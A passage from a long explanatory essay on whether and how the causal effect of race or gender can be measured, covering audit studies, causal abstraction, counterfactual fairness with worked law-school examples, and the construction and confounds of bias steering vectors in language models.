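They leave out the comma that separated race from the rest of the file because they think the prosecutor responds to one whole situation. They also reject the usual statistical term "interaction" because it suggests two separate things that then combine. They say we don't read the word "effect" by reading "e" and having it interact with "ffect".

The comparison with spelling supports only a limited conclusion. Changing the first letter of "effect" gives "affect", and we can measure how readers respond to that change even though the letter has no meaning by itself. Likewise, the new formula still contrasts two definite situations. But if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, we can't use the prosecutor's response to divide the difference between them into a part due to race and a part due to the arrest record.

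Something like co-constitution could easily happen in a language model, where the activations for "no prior arrests" may differ depending on whether the file began with "Jamal" or "Greg". A researcher could keep the activations for the arrest record as they were under "Greg" and change the rest to what "Jamal" produces, which a psychologist can't do with a person. This would separate the representation of race from that of the arrest record, but it might put the model in a state that no actual file would produce.

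### Part of the treatment or a confounder

Anyone who estimates an effect of race has to decide what to hold fixed. Researchers adjust for confounders, which are features that affect the outcome and differ between racial groups for reasons other than race. If a feature is instead part of race itself, adjusting for it removes some of the effect they wanted to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers decide which features belong in each category according to a theory they don't state.

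Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take their main example from Joshua Grossman, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, who describe how a typical study tries to estimate the effect of race, or of perceived race, on decisions about defendants. Such a study adjusts for as many other factors as possible, including criminal record and socioeconomic status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see two ways to justify this. The first is that perceiving someone's race involves no beliefs about these factors, though experiments with names have found that it does. The second is that it does involve such beliefs, but the researcher wants to exclude their effects. The study then measures only the part of the effect of perceived race that the researcher thinks is wrong to act on, presumably because people with the same record and status deserve the same treatment.

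Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think researchers can make a moral assumption of this kind as long as they state and defend it, but complain that researchers present it as a technical matter of removing bias.

They add that making two people the same in one respect can make them differ in another. Suppose prosecutors read that police arrested a Black man and a white man in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn. The location is the same, but a prosecutor may find it unsurprising for the Black man and odd for the white man.

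The meaning of a result can depend on what is held fixed. Johann Gaebler and colleagues compared Black and white arrestees with the same charges, number of earlier arrests and so on, found that prosecutors charged them at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. A study by Kohler-Hausmann found that prosecutors charged white people arrested for misdemeanors more often than Black people with matching files. This is discrimination against white people if prosecutors ought to treat identical records identically, but it may not be if prosecutors are allowed to consider that heavier policing gives Black people longer records for the same conduct. More data on charging rates wouldn't settle which standard is right.

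A researcher can avoid the dilemma by claiming only to measure the effect of changing the name on a file and leaving the other words alone. The researcher can report that effect without deciding what a perception of race includes, but faces the dilemma again if they call it the effect of race.

Researchers who build steering vectors face the same problem. Cyberey and colleagues included stereotyped traits in the texts they used to build their gender vector, which makes the stereotypes part of the treatment. A researcher who first removes the stereotypes from the vector treats them as confounders.

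### A bird that pecks at red

Mossé and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that race consists partly of names, schooling and social position. But they reject the assumption that race and its parts must all appear in the same causal model. They find this assumption in the work of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann and in that of their critics.

Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. It seems right to say that the bird pecked because the object was crimson, and also that it pecked because the object was red. The shade determines whether the bird pecks in a detailed model, and the color does in a simpler one. A model with shade and color as separate variables wouldn't be modular, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. This is a reason to keep the two variables in separate models, but not to doubt that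 red objects cause the bird to peck.

A rule called an alignment connects the models by assigning a value in the simpler model to each value in the detailed one. Here crimson and scarlet count as red, and cyan and turquoise count as blue. An alignment alone proves very little, since one can invent an alignment between any two models. It also has to be causally consistent, which means that two ways of working out the result of a change always agree:

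- Change the shade from crimson to cyan in the detailed model, see what the bird does, and then translate the result into the terms of the simpler model.
- Translate the change into one from red to blue first, and then work out the result in the simpler model.

If the simpler model and the detailed one agree for every such change, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. They would disagree if the bird pecked at scarlet but ignored crimson, because "red" would then have no definite effect on pecking, though "scarlet" would.

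The detailed model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, schooling, neighborhood and how others treat the person, and the simpler model contains race. The alignment between them comes from a theory of what race is. On a "thin" theory, race depends only on appearance and ancestry. The philosopher Paul Taylor adds people's position in areas such as employment and housing, and Charles Mills's list includes culture, experience and how people identify themselves. Intervening on race means changing enough of these features that the alignment assigns the person a different race. Race can't change unless some of these features do, but the same is true of color, which can't change unless the shade does.

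An audit study uses a second alignment, from everything about a person to what appears on the résumé. Many different people could have sent Greg's résumé, and most of them would be white. Most of those who could have sent Jamal's would be Black. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

Pr(callback | do(Black)) − Pr(callback | do(white)) = Pr(callback | do(Jamal's résumé)) − Pr(callback | do(Greg's résumé))

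and the experiment measures an effect of race itself.

### Objections to the reply

Kohler-Hausmann objects to the bundle-of-sticks account because parts of race may not keep their effects when other parts change. She thinks race has its effects because of how its parts fit together, much as diamond and graphite differ only in how their carbon atoms are arranged. For instance, an experimenter who flooded a city with résumés from people called Jamal might change what employers infer from the name. Mossé and colleagues answer that an alignment can depend on how common a name is. They expect most audit studies to be too small to disturb the alignment, though a sweeping policy change might.

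Another possible objection is that being turned down for jobs is part of the social position that constitutes race, which would make the outcome part of the cause. Mossé and colleagues reply that the callback in question hasn't happened when the employer reads the résumé, so it can't yet be part of the applicant's race.

The most serious doubt is whether any reasonable alignment for race is causally consistent. Tolbert shares this doubt, and Mossé and colleagues call it an open question whether such an alignment could be even approximately consistent across different settings.

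They also say that if the effects of race differed greatly from the effects of its parts, this would suggest that someone had specified the alignment wrongly. This reasoning is risky because if every failure shows only that we chose the wrong list of parts, no result could count against treating race as a cause. The test is informative only if researchers decide what counts as a change of race before they look at the effects.

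### What remains a moral choice

Causal abstraction doesn't determine which people to compare. Mossé and colleagues discuss *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case about an employer who had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer wouldn't have fired, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but they disagreed about what else should change with it.

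A similar question arises if a man and a woman attend job interviews with the same résumé, both wearing skirts and makeup. Their clothes match, but the woman is following the usual norms for her gender and the man isn't. If we assume a single model, holding clothing fixed implies that clothing is separate from gender. Mossé and colleagues avoid this implication by allowing that a researcher can believe clothing is part of gender and still hold it fixed, because she wants to know whether employers treat men who ignore gender norms as well as women who follow them.

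The same is true of audit studies whose résumés describe very few real people. Mossé and colleagues think that such a comparison can still matter if the people in it deserve the same treatment. They also think that how consistent an alignment must be is partly a moral question, and they don't claim to have defended the assumptions that audit studies need.

So they agree with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that nobody can identify discrimination without moral judgment, but they deny that this makes the finding any less causal. They also recast constitutive explanation in causal terms, using the example of Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". One can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or whether she could watch it if childhood were different, for instance if parents didn't supervise what children watch. When Kohler-Hausmann uses the meaning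 of whiteness to explain why a driver escaped a speeding ticket, she can be understood as making a claim of the second kind, about what would happen if race itself were different.

I think Mossé and colleagues are right about this in principle, but each particular case still needs evidence that the effects of race are consistent enough.

### Setting a total without setting its parts

A numerical example makes it easier to see what goes wrong when an alignment isn't consistent. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use total cholesterol, which includes LDL, the harmful kind, and HDL, the protective kind. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if only one is high. The table gives the risk of heart disease in two invented populations.

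| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk in population A | Risk in population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In population A, setting someone's total to medium gives them a heart disease risk of either 10 or 80 per cent, depending on how one does it. The overall risk there is about 48 per cent, so the intervention might help or harm. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. Observing people who already have a medium total wouldn't reveal its effect either. Given how common each combination is in the example, about 61 per cent of these people have heart disease, and neither way of setting the total produces that rate.

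A randomized trial might not expose the problem. A trial of a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL would find a risk of 10 per cent at a medium total. The data wouldn't show that another drug could produce the same total with a risk of 80 per cent.

In population B, the risk of heart disease at a medium total is 30 per cent whichever way one reaches that total, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. It may not have a definite effect on other outcomes. In the same example, 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of those with low HDL have another disease, and the risk of that disease at a medium total still depends on how one reaches it. A variable can therefore be a good summary for one outcome but not for another.

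### A consistency test for language models

A neural network is modular at the level of its activations, since overwriting them at one layer doesn't change how later layers compute. The argument from modularity therefore applies to the claim that the overwritten activations amount to race, which is an alignment in Mossé and colleagues' sense, and not to the intervention itself. Researchers use causal abstraction to study neural networks, often through interchange interventions, which replace part of one input's activation with the corresponding part from another input.

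One possible test is to compare how several ways of changing a candidate from white to Black affect a single outcome, such as the probability that a model recommends an interview. A researcher could change the name, the college, the dialect of a cover letter or an explicit statement of race, or apply steering vectors built from each kind of text. The researcher would adjust the strength of each change, where possible, so that all of them shift the model's answer about the candidate's race by the same amount, and then apply them to the same résumés.

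Under Mossé and colleagues' standard for approximate consistency, the average effect must be very close to almost all of the individual effects. Suppose changing the name lowers the chance of an interview by 6 percentage points, changing the college lowers it by 5, and changing the dialect lowers it by 7. The average drop of 6 points describes all three effects fairly well. Now suppose the name lowers the chance by 1 point, the college raises it by 4, and the dialect lowers it by 12. The average drop of 3 points describes none of them, so the researcher has found three effects but no single race variable for this decision. An experiment that changed only names would not have revealed this, just as a trial with one drug would not have revealed the ambiguity in total cholesterol.

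If the test fails, the effects may differ because the model responds differently to different parts of race, or because a college also affects the decision through its prestige. Swapping one predominantly white college for another of different prestige would help distinguish these explanations. Sometimes finer categories will restore consistency. Mossé and colleagues suggest this for gender, where men who follow gender norms and men who don't might need separate values if employers treat them very differently.

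A model can also pass the test without responding to race. If it ignores everything on the list, all the effects are zero and therefore agree. The effects may also agree because every change to the résumé also changes the same correlate of race. If each one makes the model treat the candidate as poorer, and only poverty affects the decision, the consistent variable that the test finds is class. One could check for this by adding a candidate whom the résumé describes as Black and from a wealthy family. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might object that this candidate differs from the others in race as well as class, since they think that expectations about wealth are part of what people perceive when they perceive race.

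## Counterfactual fairness and the objections to it

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wrote partly for computer scientists, who had begun to define fairness with causal diagrams. The best-known definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. As a formula:

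P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value and a′ is some other value. X is everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. U is the set of background variables, which are unrecorded facts about the person, such as talent or luck, that nothing in the causal model causes. The arrow means that we set the attribute ourselves. Both sides describe the same person, so the equation requires that changing her race leave the probability of each possible prediction the same.

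Counterfactual fairness differs from an audit study in two ways. First, the equation has to hold for every individual, whereas the average effect could be zero even if the model favors half the applicants and penalizes the other half. Second, the rest of the résumé doesn't stay fixed when race changes, so if race affected an applicant's grades, her grades change too.

### The three steps

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, which recorded race, sex, college grades (GPA), entrance exam scores and first-year law school grades. A school might want to predict the first-year grades of its applicants. In one version of their model, each recorded grade or score is a sum of a constant, an effect of race, an effect of sex and a leftover term for the individual. With invented numbers, and leaving out sex, two of the equations might be:

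GPA = 3.0 + 0.3 × R + e₁

exam = 30 + 6 × R + e₂

R is 1 for white applicants and 0 for Black applicants. Suppose the school admits anyone for whom 10 × GPA + exam comes to at least 70. Simone is Black, with a GPA of 3.2 and an exam score of 34. Her total is 66, so the school rejects her. To find out what would have happened had she been white, we follow three steps:

1. Infer the background variables. Simone's GPA is 0.2 above the 3.0 that the equation gives for a Black applicant, and her exam score is 4 above 30. So e₁ is 0.2 and e₂ is 4.
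2. Set the attribute. Change R from 0 to 1 and leave everything else in the equations alone.
3. Recompute. Her GPA becomes 3.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.5 and her exam score becomes 30 + 6 + 4 = 40. The total is 75, and the school admits her.

The rule is therefore unfair to Simone, even though it never uses race. A rule based only on e₁ and e₂ would be fair, because neither changes in the second step. Kusner and colleagues built such a predictor, and another based on a single inferred variable they called knowledge. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 with the leftover terms and 0.929 with knowledge. The increase in error is small, and it's hard to say how much of it matters, since Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex also bias the first-year grades.

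### Changing one arrow

The answer for Simone depends on the arrow from race to the exam. Another researcher might think that race has no effect on exam scores, and that Black applicants score lower on average because of where they grew up, which this researcher does not treat as an effect of race. Without that arrow, Simone's exam score stays at 34 when R changes. Her GPA still rises to 3.5, but her total is 69, so the school rejects her either way and the rule does not discriminate against her under this model.

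More data may not settle which researcher is right. Kusner and colleagues admit that counterfactual assumptions are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They describe their causal models as provisional conjectures.

They also give a pair of examples in which adding an arrow to the causal graph changes whether a method is fair. In the first, aggressive drivers and members of one race are both more likely to drive red cars, but only aggression causes accidents. In the simplest version, color = race + aggression, and accidents = aggression. An insurer who predicts accidents from color alone will overcharge careful drivers of that race. To make the prediction fair, the insurer has to use race too, subtracting it from color to leave aggression.

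The second example replaces cars with neighborhoods and accidents with arrests. Its causal graph has one more arrow, from neighborhood to arrests, because living in a heavily policed neighborhood itself leads to arrests. Now arrests = background + neighborhood, where neighborhood = race + background. The best prediction from race and neighborhood is race + 2 × background, which changes when race does, so the method that was fair in the insurance example is unfair here.

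Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measured how much such assumptions matter. They invented a dataset with one protected attribute and two other features, and had an algorithm propose causal graphs that fit it. When they required the attribute to come before both features, changing the attribute turned about 58 per cent of a simple classifier's negative decisions into positive ones. When they dropped that requirement and instead ruled out an arrow from the attribute to the first feature, the figure was 0.4 per cent. This second figure had a narrow margin of error, so an auditor who began with the wrong assumption could have confidently reported no discrimination.

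The choice of graph doesn't always affect the result so much. Valério and colleagues repeated the exercise with court records from Broward County, Florida, and three classifiers that predicted reoffending without seeing race. They assumed that no other variable in the data causes race, age or sex. Among the white defendants whom one classifier predicted wouldn't reoffend, about 27 per cent would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. That figure ranged only from about 25 to 29 per cent across the plausible graphs.

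### Fair and unfair routes

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the attribute as a problem, which is sometimes too strict. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one gender, where a medical model ought to make different predictions for men and women. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, discuss Berkeley admissions, where women got in less often because they applied to more competitive departments. They don't think this is unfair. Kusner and colleagues say much the same, provided we regard the choice of department as the applicant's own.

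In path-specific fairness, someone labels each route from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair. We then change the attribute only along the unfair routes. Chiappa and Gillam correct the features that lie on those routes and keep whatever else they tell us about the person. For Simone there are four possibilities, depending on which routes we call unfair:

| Unfair routes | GPA | Exam | Total | Decision |
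|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.2 | 34 | 66 | Reject |
| Through GPA only | 3.5 | 34 | 69 | Reject |
| Through the exam only | 3.2 | 40 | 72 | Admit |
| Both | 3.5 | 40 | 75 | Admit |

A single feature can also lie on both kinds of route. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an admissions example in which race affects a student's educational opportunities. These opportunities affect her test score partly by preparing her for college and partly through coaching for the test. A college might accept the effect of preparation and object to the effect of coaching. It would then recompute her score with the opportunities she would have had as a member of another race but the preparation she actually has.

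Lily Hu doubts that anyone can choose the labels and adjustments in a principled way. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), she imagines Jamal, a Black student with a GPA of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and asks who his white counterpart is. He could be a white student at the same school with a 3.7. He could instead have a 3.9, if we add the gap between Black and white students at that school, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, if we use the national gap. These gaps are equally factual, so we can't choose between them on factual grounds. Hu suspects that people judge the labels by whether they like the resulting decisions, in which case the causal calculation adds nothing to the moral judgment they started with.

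She is right that the labels are moral judgments, but we can still learn something new from the calculation. It shows that the insurer who ignores race is not the fair one, which would surprise many people.

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a problem that remains even if everyone agrees on the graph and the labels. They prove that admissions policies that satisfy the common causal definitions of fairness almost always lead to fewer degrees and a less diverse student body than a college could achieve by aiming directly for graduation and diversity. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications.

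### Whether the calculation needs a theory of race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object to the second of the three steps. Changing R from 0 to 1 is easy, but to know what we have supposed about Simone, we need to know what race is. They consider three views of race. Racial skeptics think there are no races, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists think that race consists partly of relations of power between groups, and that we should keep the concept to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that we can change one person's race in this sense while leaving those relations as they are. The third view, that race is a set of inherited physical traits, would allow the calculation, but they reject it as scientifically outdated.

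Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They call it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They say that setting A is shorthand for many specific interventions, which might each be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. They also say that experiments with names on job applications intervene on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what it is to perceive race, so we would still have to say what race is first.

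This reply is too strong as a point about the experiments, because a researcher needs a theory of race only to call the result an effect of race or to choose one aspect of race over another. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that changing an applicant's zip code would have given a different result from changing the name.

But the remark about names gives little support to the law school calculation. If an experimenter put a white-sounding name on Simone's application, her GPA would still be 3.2 and her exam score 34, and this school's rule would reject her again. The three steps instead estimate the grades she would have earned if she had been white, which changing her name could not reveal. The name experiments show that employers respond to a cue of race, but not that 0.3 and 6 are the right numbers to add to her GPA and exam score.

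Kasirzadeh and Smart take counterfactual fairness to require that everything else about a person stays the same when their race is changed. Kusner and colleagues require this only of things that race doesn't affect. Correcting this reading answers the complaint that the method reduces race to something like skin color, but we still need a theory of what race is and does to decide which features should change with it. Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how we could know which features don't depend on race.

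We can also keep using such counterfactuals even though they need a theory. The philosopher Sara Bernstein, in *Social Dependence*, compares the claim that police would have let a Black woman drive on if she weren't Black with the claim that the tulips near Lakeshore Drive would have bloomed sooner if she weren't Black. The first seems true and the second false, even if being Black is so essential to her that she couldn't have been otherwise. Bernstein agrees that what we should vary depends on what race is. To ask whether people would have called Barack Obama "articulate" if he hadn't been Black, she says, we have to vary his name, how he presents himself and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago, as well as his skin color.

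### Keeping race fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) look for a way to do without the second step. Loftus also co-wrote the 2017 definition. The three researchers use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the person's race and all the equations fixed and change the starting conditions instead. They can then ask what would have to be different for this person, as she is, to get another outcome.

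In their simplest example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications, so only minority candidates need the qualifications. The two groups have different opportunities, and we can see this without imagining any candidate as a member of the other group.

The same reasoning applies to Simone. A Black applicant whose grades and exam score are average for her group has 60 points, so she needs 10 more from her background variables to reach 70. An average white applicant has 69 and needs 1 more. Simone's background variables add 6 points, which would be more than enough for an average white applicant but leave her 4 short.

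The method's main advantage is that it doesn't assume modularity, because nobody intervenes on anything. But it still needs the equations. The 10 points and the 1 point come from treating race as one variable and exam scores as another that depends on it. If exam results are part of what race is, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might argue, the equations misdescribe race whether or not anyone intervenes.

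The method would also tell a court only how much more Simone would have needed, not whether her race made the difference in her case. And someone has to choose an "opportunity set", the features that count as a person's opportunities, and a rule for how far the starting conditions may vary. Bynum and colleagues applied the method to the law school data and found that the choice mattered a great deal. When they counted the exam score itself as an opportunity, every predictor they tried failed their test of equal opportunity, including one that guessed at random. They conclude that when opportunities are unequal to begin with, the remedy may have to be a change in society rather than in the predictor. Their way of computing these counterfactuals also relies on brute-force sampling, which doesn't scale to large problems.

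### When nobody writes down a graph

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has complained that causal methods in machine learning rely on assumptions nobody can support when the data contain so many variables. In a statistics blog post about his talk, Jessica (2023) concluded that researchers are often left with a very hard social science problem. Steering a language model seems to avoid this problem because the researcher never draws a causal graph.

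The three steps still have rough equivalents. The activations the model computes from the actual résumé replace the inferred background variables. Pushing them along a direction sets the attribute, and the later layers recompute the answer. This last step is more certain than it was for Simone, because the later layers are known calculations, whereas the law school equations are guesses.

The assumptions about race are now built into the push through the examples the researcher used to define the direction, which determine what it changes besides race. One researcher might use pairs of résumés that are identical except for the names. Both résumés in a pair list the same GPA, so the direction may have little to do with grades, and the result resembles the first row of the table. Another might compare real résumés from Black and white applicants, whose grades and schools also differ. If the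 model represents those differences, they become part of the direction, and the push may act more like the last row.

Kusner and colleagues argue that any method that claims to extract "fair" components from data must rely on counterfactual assumptions. In the law school model, someone who thinks race has no effect on exam scores can find the 6 in the equation and object to it. With a steering vector, she would have to read the example texts and then test what else the vector changes.

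## How a direction is extracted and applied

A short calculation turns the example texts into a steering vector. Most researchers use difference in means. They run two contrasting sets of texts, A and B, through the model and record one activation per text, usually at the last word position of a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average for A minus the average for B:

v = mean of h(x) over A − mean of h(x) over B

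Here h(x) is the activation for text x. For the printer sentences, v is (5, 4) − (1, 2) = (4, 2).

If every text in A has a partner in B, subtracting within each pair and averaging the differences gives the same vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this paired version, known as contrastive activation addition, and an alternative that uses principal component analysis to find the single direction that best accounts for the differences between partners. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, use principal components but say that averaging works similarly.

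Each layer gives a different vector, and the best layer varies. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) got the best results from layers 13 to 15 in all six of their models. For a different task, Cyberey and colleagues chose layers between 25 and 37 in seven of their eight models. A vector from such a late layer may partly reflect the word the model is about to produce.

### Weighting texts by the model's own answers

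Difference in means gives every text the same weight, even if the model is nearly certain that one text describes a woman and barely leans that way for another. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, the published version of their paper on sensing and steering stereotypes, propose a weighted mean difference instead. They ask the model which gender a sentence indicates, start its reply with words such as "The gender mentioned is", and calculate a score from the probabilities of the next word:

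s(x) = P(female words) − P(male words)

The female words include "she", "woman" and "feminine". Sentences that score above 0.05 form set A, those below −0.05 form set B, and the rest count as neutral. Nobody has to label the sentences. If h₀ is the average activation of the neutral sentences, the vector for the female side is

v_A = Σ s(x) × (h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x), summed over A

The male side works the same way. The researchers then scale v_A and v_B to length 1 and subtract one from the other.

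Suppose set A has only two sentences, one at (5, 4) with a score of 0.9 and one at (3, 5) with a score of 0.1. Their plain average is (4, 4.5), but the weighted average is (4.8, 4.1), which is closer to the sentence the model scored higher. The neutral baseline, h₀, matters only because of the scaling. If the two sides weren't scaled, h₀ would cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Scaling makes them count equally even if the female sentences lie further from neutral than the male ones.

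In the earlier version of the paper, Cyberey and colleagues compared the two methods on eight open models. They used sentences that ChatGPT had written around stereotypically gendered adjectives, and replaced the explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in half of them. They then measured how closely the positions of held-out sentences along the vector correlated with the model's scores. The weighted method gave a higher correlation in six models and tied in two. The correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.88 for Qwen-7B and from 0.84 to 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, while both methods reached 0.95 for Ministral-8B.

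They also removed each activation's component along the vector and measured how far the model still leaned towards one gender. For Qwen-7B, the typical size of that lean fell from 0.51 to 0.32 with difference in means and to 0.12 with the weighted version. For Ministral-8B, difference in means did slightly better than the weighted version.

This is good evidence that the weighted vector tracks the gender a model attributes to someone, but the vector may also include stereotypes. For example, if a model answers "female" for a sentence about a compassionate person of unstated gender, the method puts that sentence in the female set. The same can happen with race. When Cyberey and colleagues later extracted race vectors from sentences in two dialects, the model often associated a sentence with a different group from the one on its label.

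### Why a direction picks up other features

The linear representation hypothesis suggests a simple picture in which an activation is a sum of features:

h(x) = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is the direction for one feature, such as gender or formality, and each f(x) is the amount of that feature in text x. The term b is the same for every text. If we average this over A and over B and subtract, b disappears and we get

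v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …

where Δ₁ is the average amount of feature 1 in A minus its average amount in B, and so on. The vector therefore contains every feature whose average differs between the two sets, in proportion to the difference. A feature with equal averages drops out, however much it varies within each set. Calling the sets "female" and "male" has no effect on the calculation.

An invented example with two features, gender and warmth, shows how much this can matter. On the graph paper, gender runs across and warmth, meaning how caring a person seems, runs up. The matched printer sentences gave an arrow of (4, 2). Now suppose a researcher collects ordinary texts instead of matched ones, and that describing someone in a caring job adds 5 to warmth. Eighty per cent of the texts about women describe caring jobs, compared with 20 per cent of the texts about men:

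average warmth for women = 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8

average warmth for men = 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3

The gap in gender is still 4, but the gap in warmth is now 5, so the arrow moves warmth by 1.25 for each unit of gender, compared with 0.5 for the arrow from the matched sentences. Of the 5 units of warmth, 3 come from the mix of jobs in the texts and 2 from the model's association between women and warmth.

Suppose the model's later layers score candidates for a technical job as 0.2 × gender − 0.4 × warmth. Three researchers each push a candidate one unit towards "female":

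| Arrow built from | Change in gender | Change in warmth | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender axis alone | 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Matched sentences | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary texts | 1 | 1.25 | −0.3 |

One of the three could report that the model favors women, another that it ignores gender, and the third that it discriminates against women, all without making an arithmetic mistake.

### Imbalance in the texts

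Better texts can remove the 3 units that came from the mix of jobs. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, show the problem in a text-to-image model. They built an age direction from prompts such as "a shot of a young woman" and "a shot of a old man", and it changed the gender of people in the images as well as their age. The direction changed gender less when they wrote "person" in both prompts and averaged only over the activations for "young" and "old".

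Gender is easy to balance here because the gendered word is visible in the prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length among the features that difference in means can pick up, and warns that some imbalance may remain even after a researcher balances the obvious ones.

### Association in the model

The remaining two units are harder to deal with, because they appear even when the sentences match perfectly. If the word "woman" by itself raises warmth in the model, every text that indicates a woman raises it too.

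*Guilt by Association* (2026) provides evidence that models make such associations. The experiments tested nine models on concepts (objects or activities) that people stereotypically link to one gender. In some prompts, the concept was present in the scene but had nothing to do with the person described. When the researchers asked for that person's likely gender, female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 per cent to 34.8 per cent. Averaged over all the concepts, the shift was 73 per cent as large as when the person was actively involved with the concept. These experiments tested associations from concept to gender, whereas a gender arrow picks up associations from gender to concept. But it would be surprising if the link worked only one way.

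A researcher who wants to change gender without changing warmth could find a warmth direction and subtract its share from the gender arrow. If the warmth direction were perfect, pointing straight up the page, (4, 2) would become (4, 0). But the warmth direction also has to come from texts, perhaps about kind and cold people, and the same association between gender and warmth affects it. If the model slightly associates kindness with "female", the warmth arrow might be (1, 5). Removing the part of (4, 2) that lies along (1, 5) leaves about (3.5, −0.7), and pushing along this corrected arrow would make candidates seem colder.

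Even a perfect correction requires someone to decide that warmth isn't part of gender. Some methods make such decisions automatically. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes one that suppresses variation the target group shares with other groups. Warmth varies among both men and women, so the method would probably suppress it. That may suit a study of hiring, but the method would do the same for a researcher who considers warmth part of how the model represents gender.

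### What the contrasting texts compare

Researchers have built vectors labelled "race" or "gender" from very different texts. Features with the same average on both sides of a contrast drop out, so we can roughly predict what each kind of contrast will contain.

| Contrast | Example | What differs between the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "She fixed the printer" / "He fixed the printer" | Gender and whatever the model associates with it |
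| Names | Lakisha / Emily | Race, and perhaps class, age and how common the name is |
| Dialect | A tweet in African American English / the same tweet in mainstream English | Race, and perhaps formality, region and spelling |
| Explicit labels | "The applicant is Black" / "The applicant is white" | Stated race and whatever the model associates with it |
| Stereotype sentences | A stereotyped statement / one that contradicts the stereotype | Whether the text stereotypes |
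| Bias questions | A stereotyped answer / "Not enough information" | Whether the answer stereotypes, and whether it commits to anyone |

Explicit labels require the least inference, but only if both sets have them. Comparing "a Black applicant" with "an applicant" would also capture whether the text mentions race at all.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) built vectors from pairs of prompts with names from different racial groups and, as a placebo, from pairs with two white names or two Black names. The placebo vectors were much shorter and much less effective at turning the model's approvals into denials, so the original vector didn't arise merely because two names are different words. Class could still have contributed to it, because any class differences tend to average out in the placebo when both sides use names from the same racial group. A placebo with working-class white names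 on one side and upper-class white names on the other would be more informative about class.

The choice of contrast also affects the direction. Cyberey and colleagues built one race vector from dialect and another from texts in which people wrote once as themselves and once as someone of another race. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, and 0.58 for a legal model, Saul-7B, where the two vectors came from different layers. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the two race vectors clearly share something, although a cosine of 0.7 still means an angle of about 45 degrees.

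A direction can be extracted from prompts that differ in writing style and don't mention gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) contrasted prompts in styles associated with women and with men. Steering the model moderately towards the style associated with women made its answers hedge more, with phrases like "I'm not sure if". A vector like this could help show how a model treats tentative users, but calling it a gender vector would assume that hedging is part of gender.

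### Directions that track stereotyping

The last two contrasts in the table hardly vary race or gender. StereoSet pairs sentences that express a stereotype about a group with sentences that contradict it. Both sentences in a pair concern the same group, so the contrast largely cancels out race or gender and leaves the difference between stereotyping and not stereotyping.

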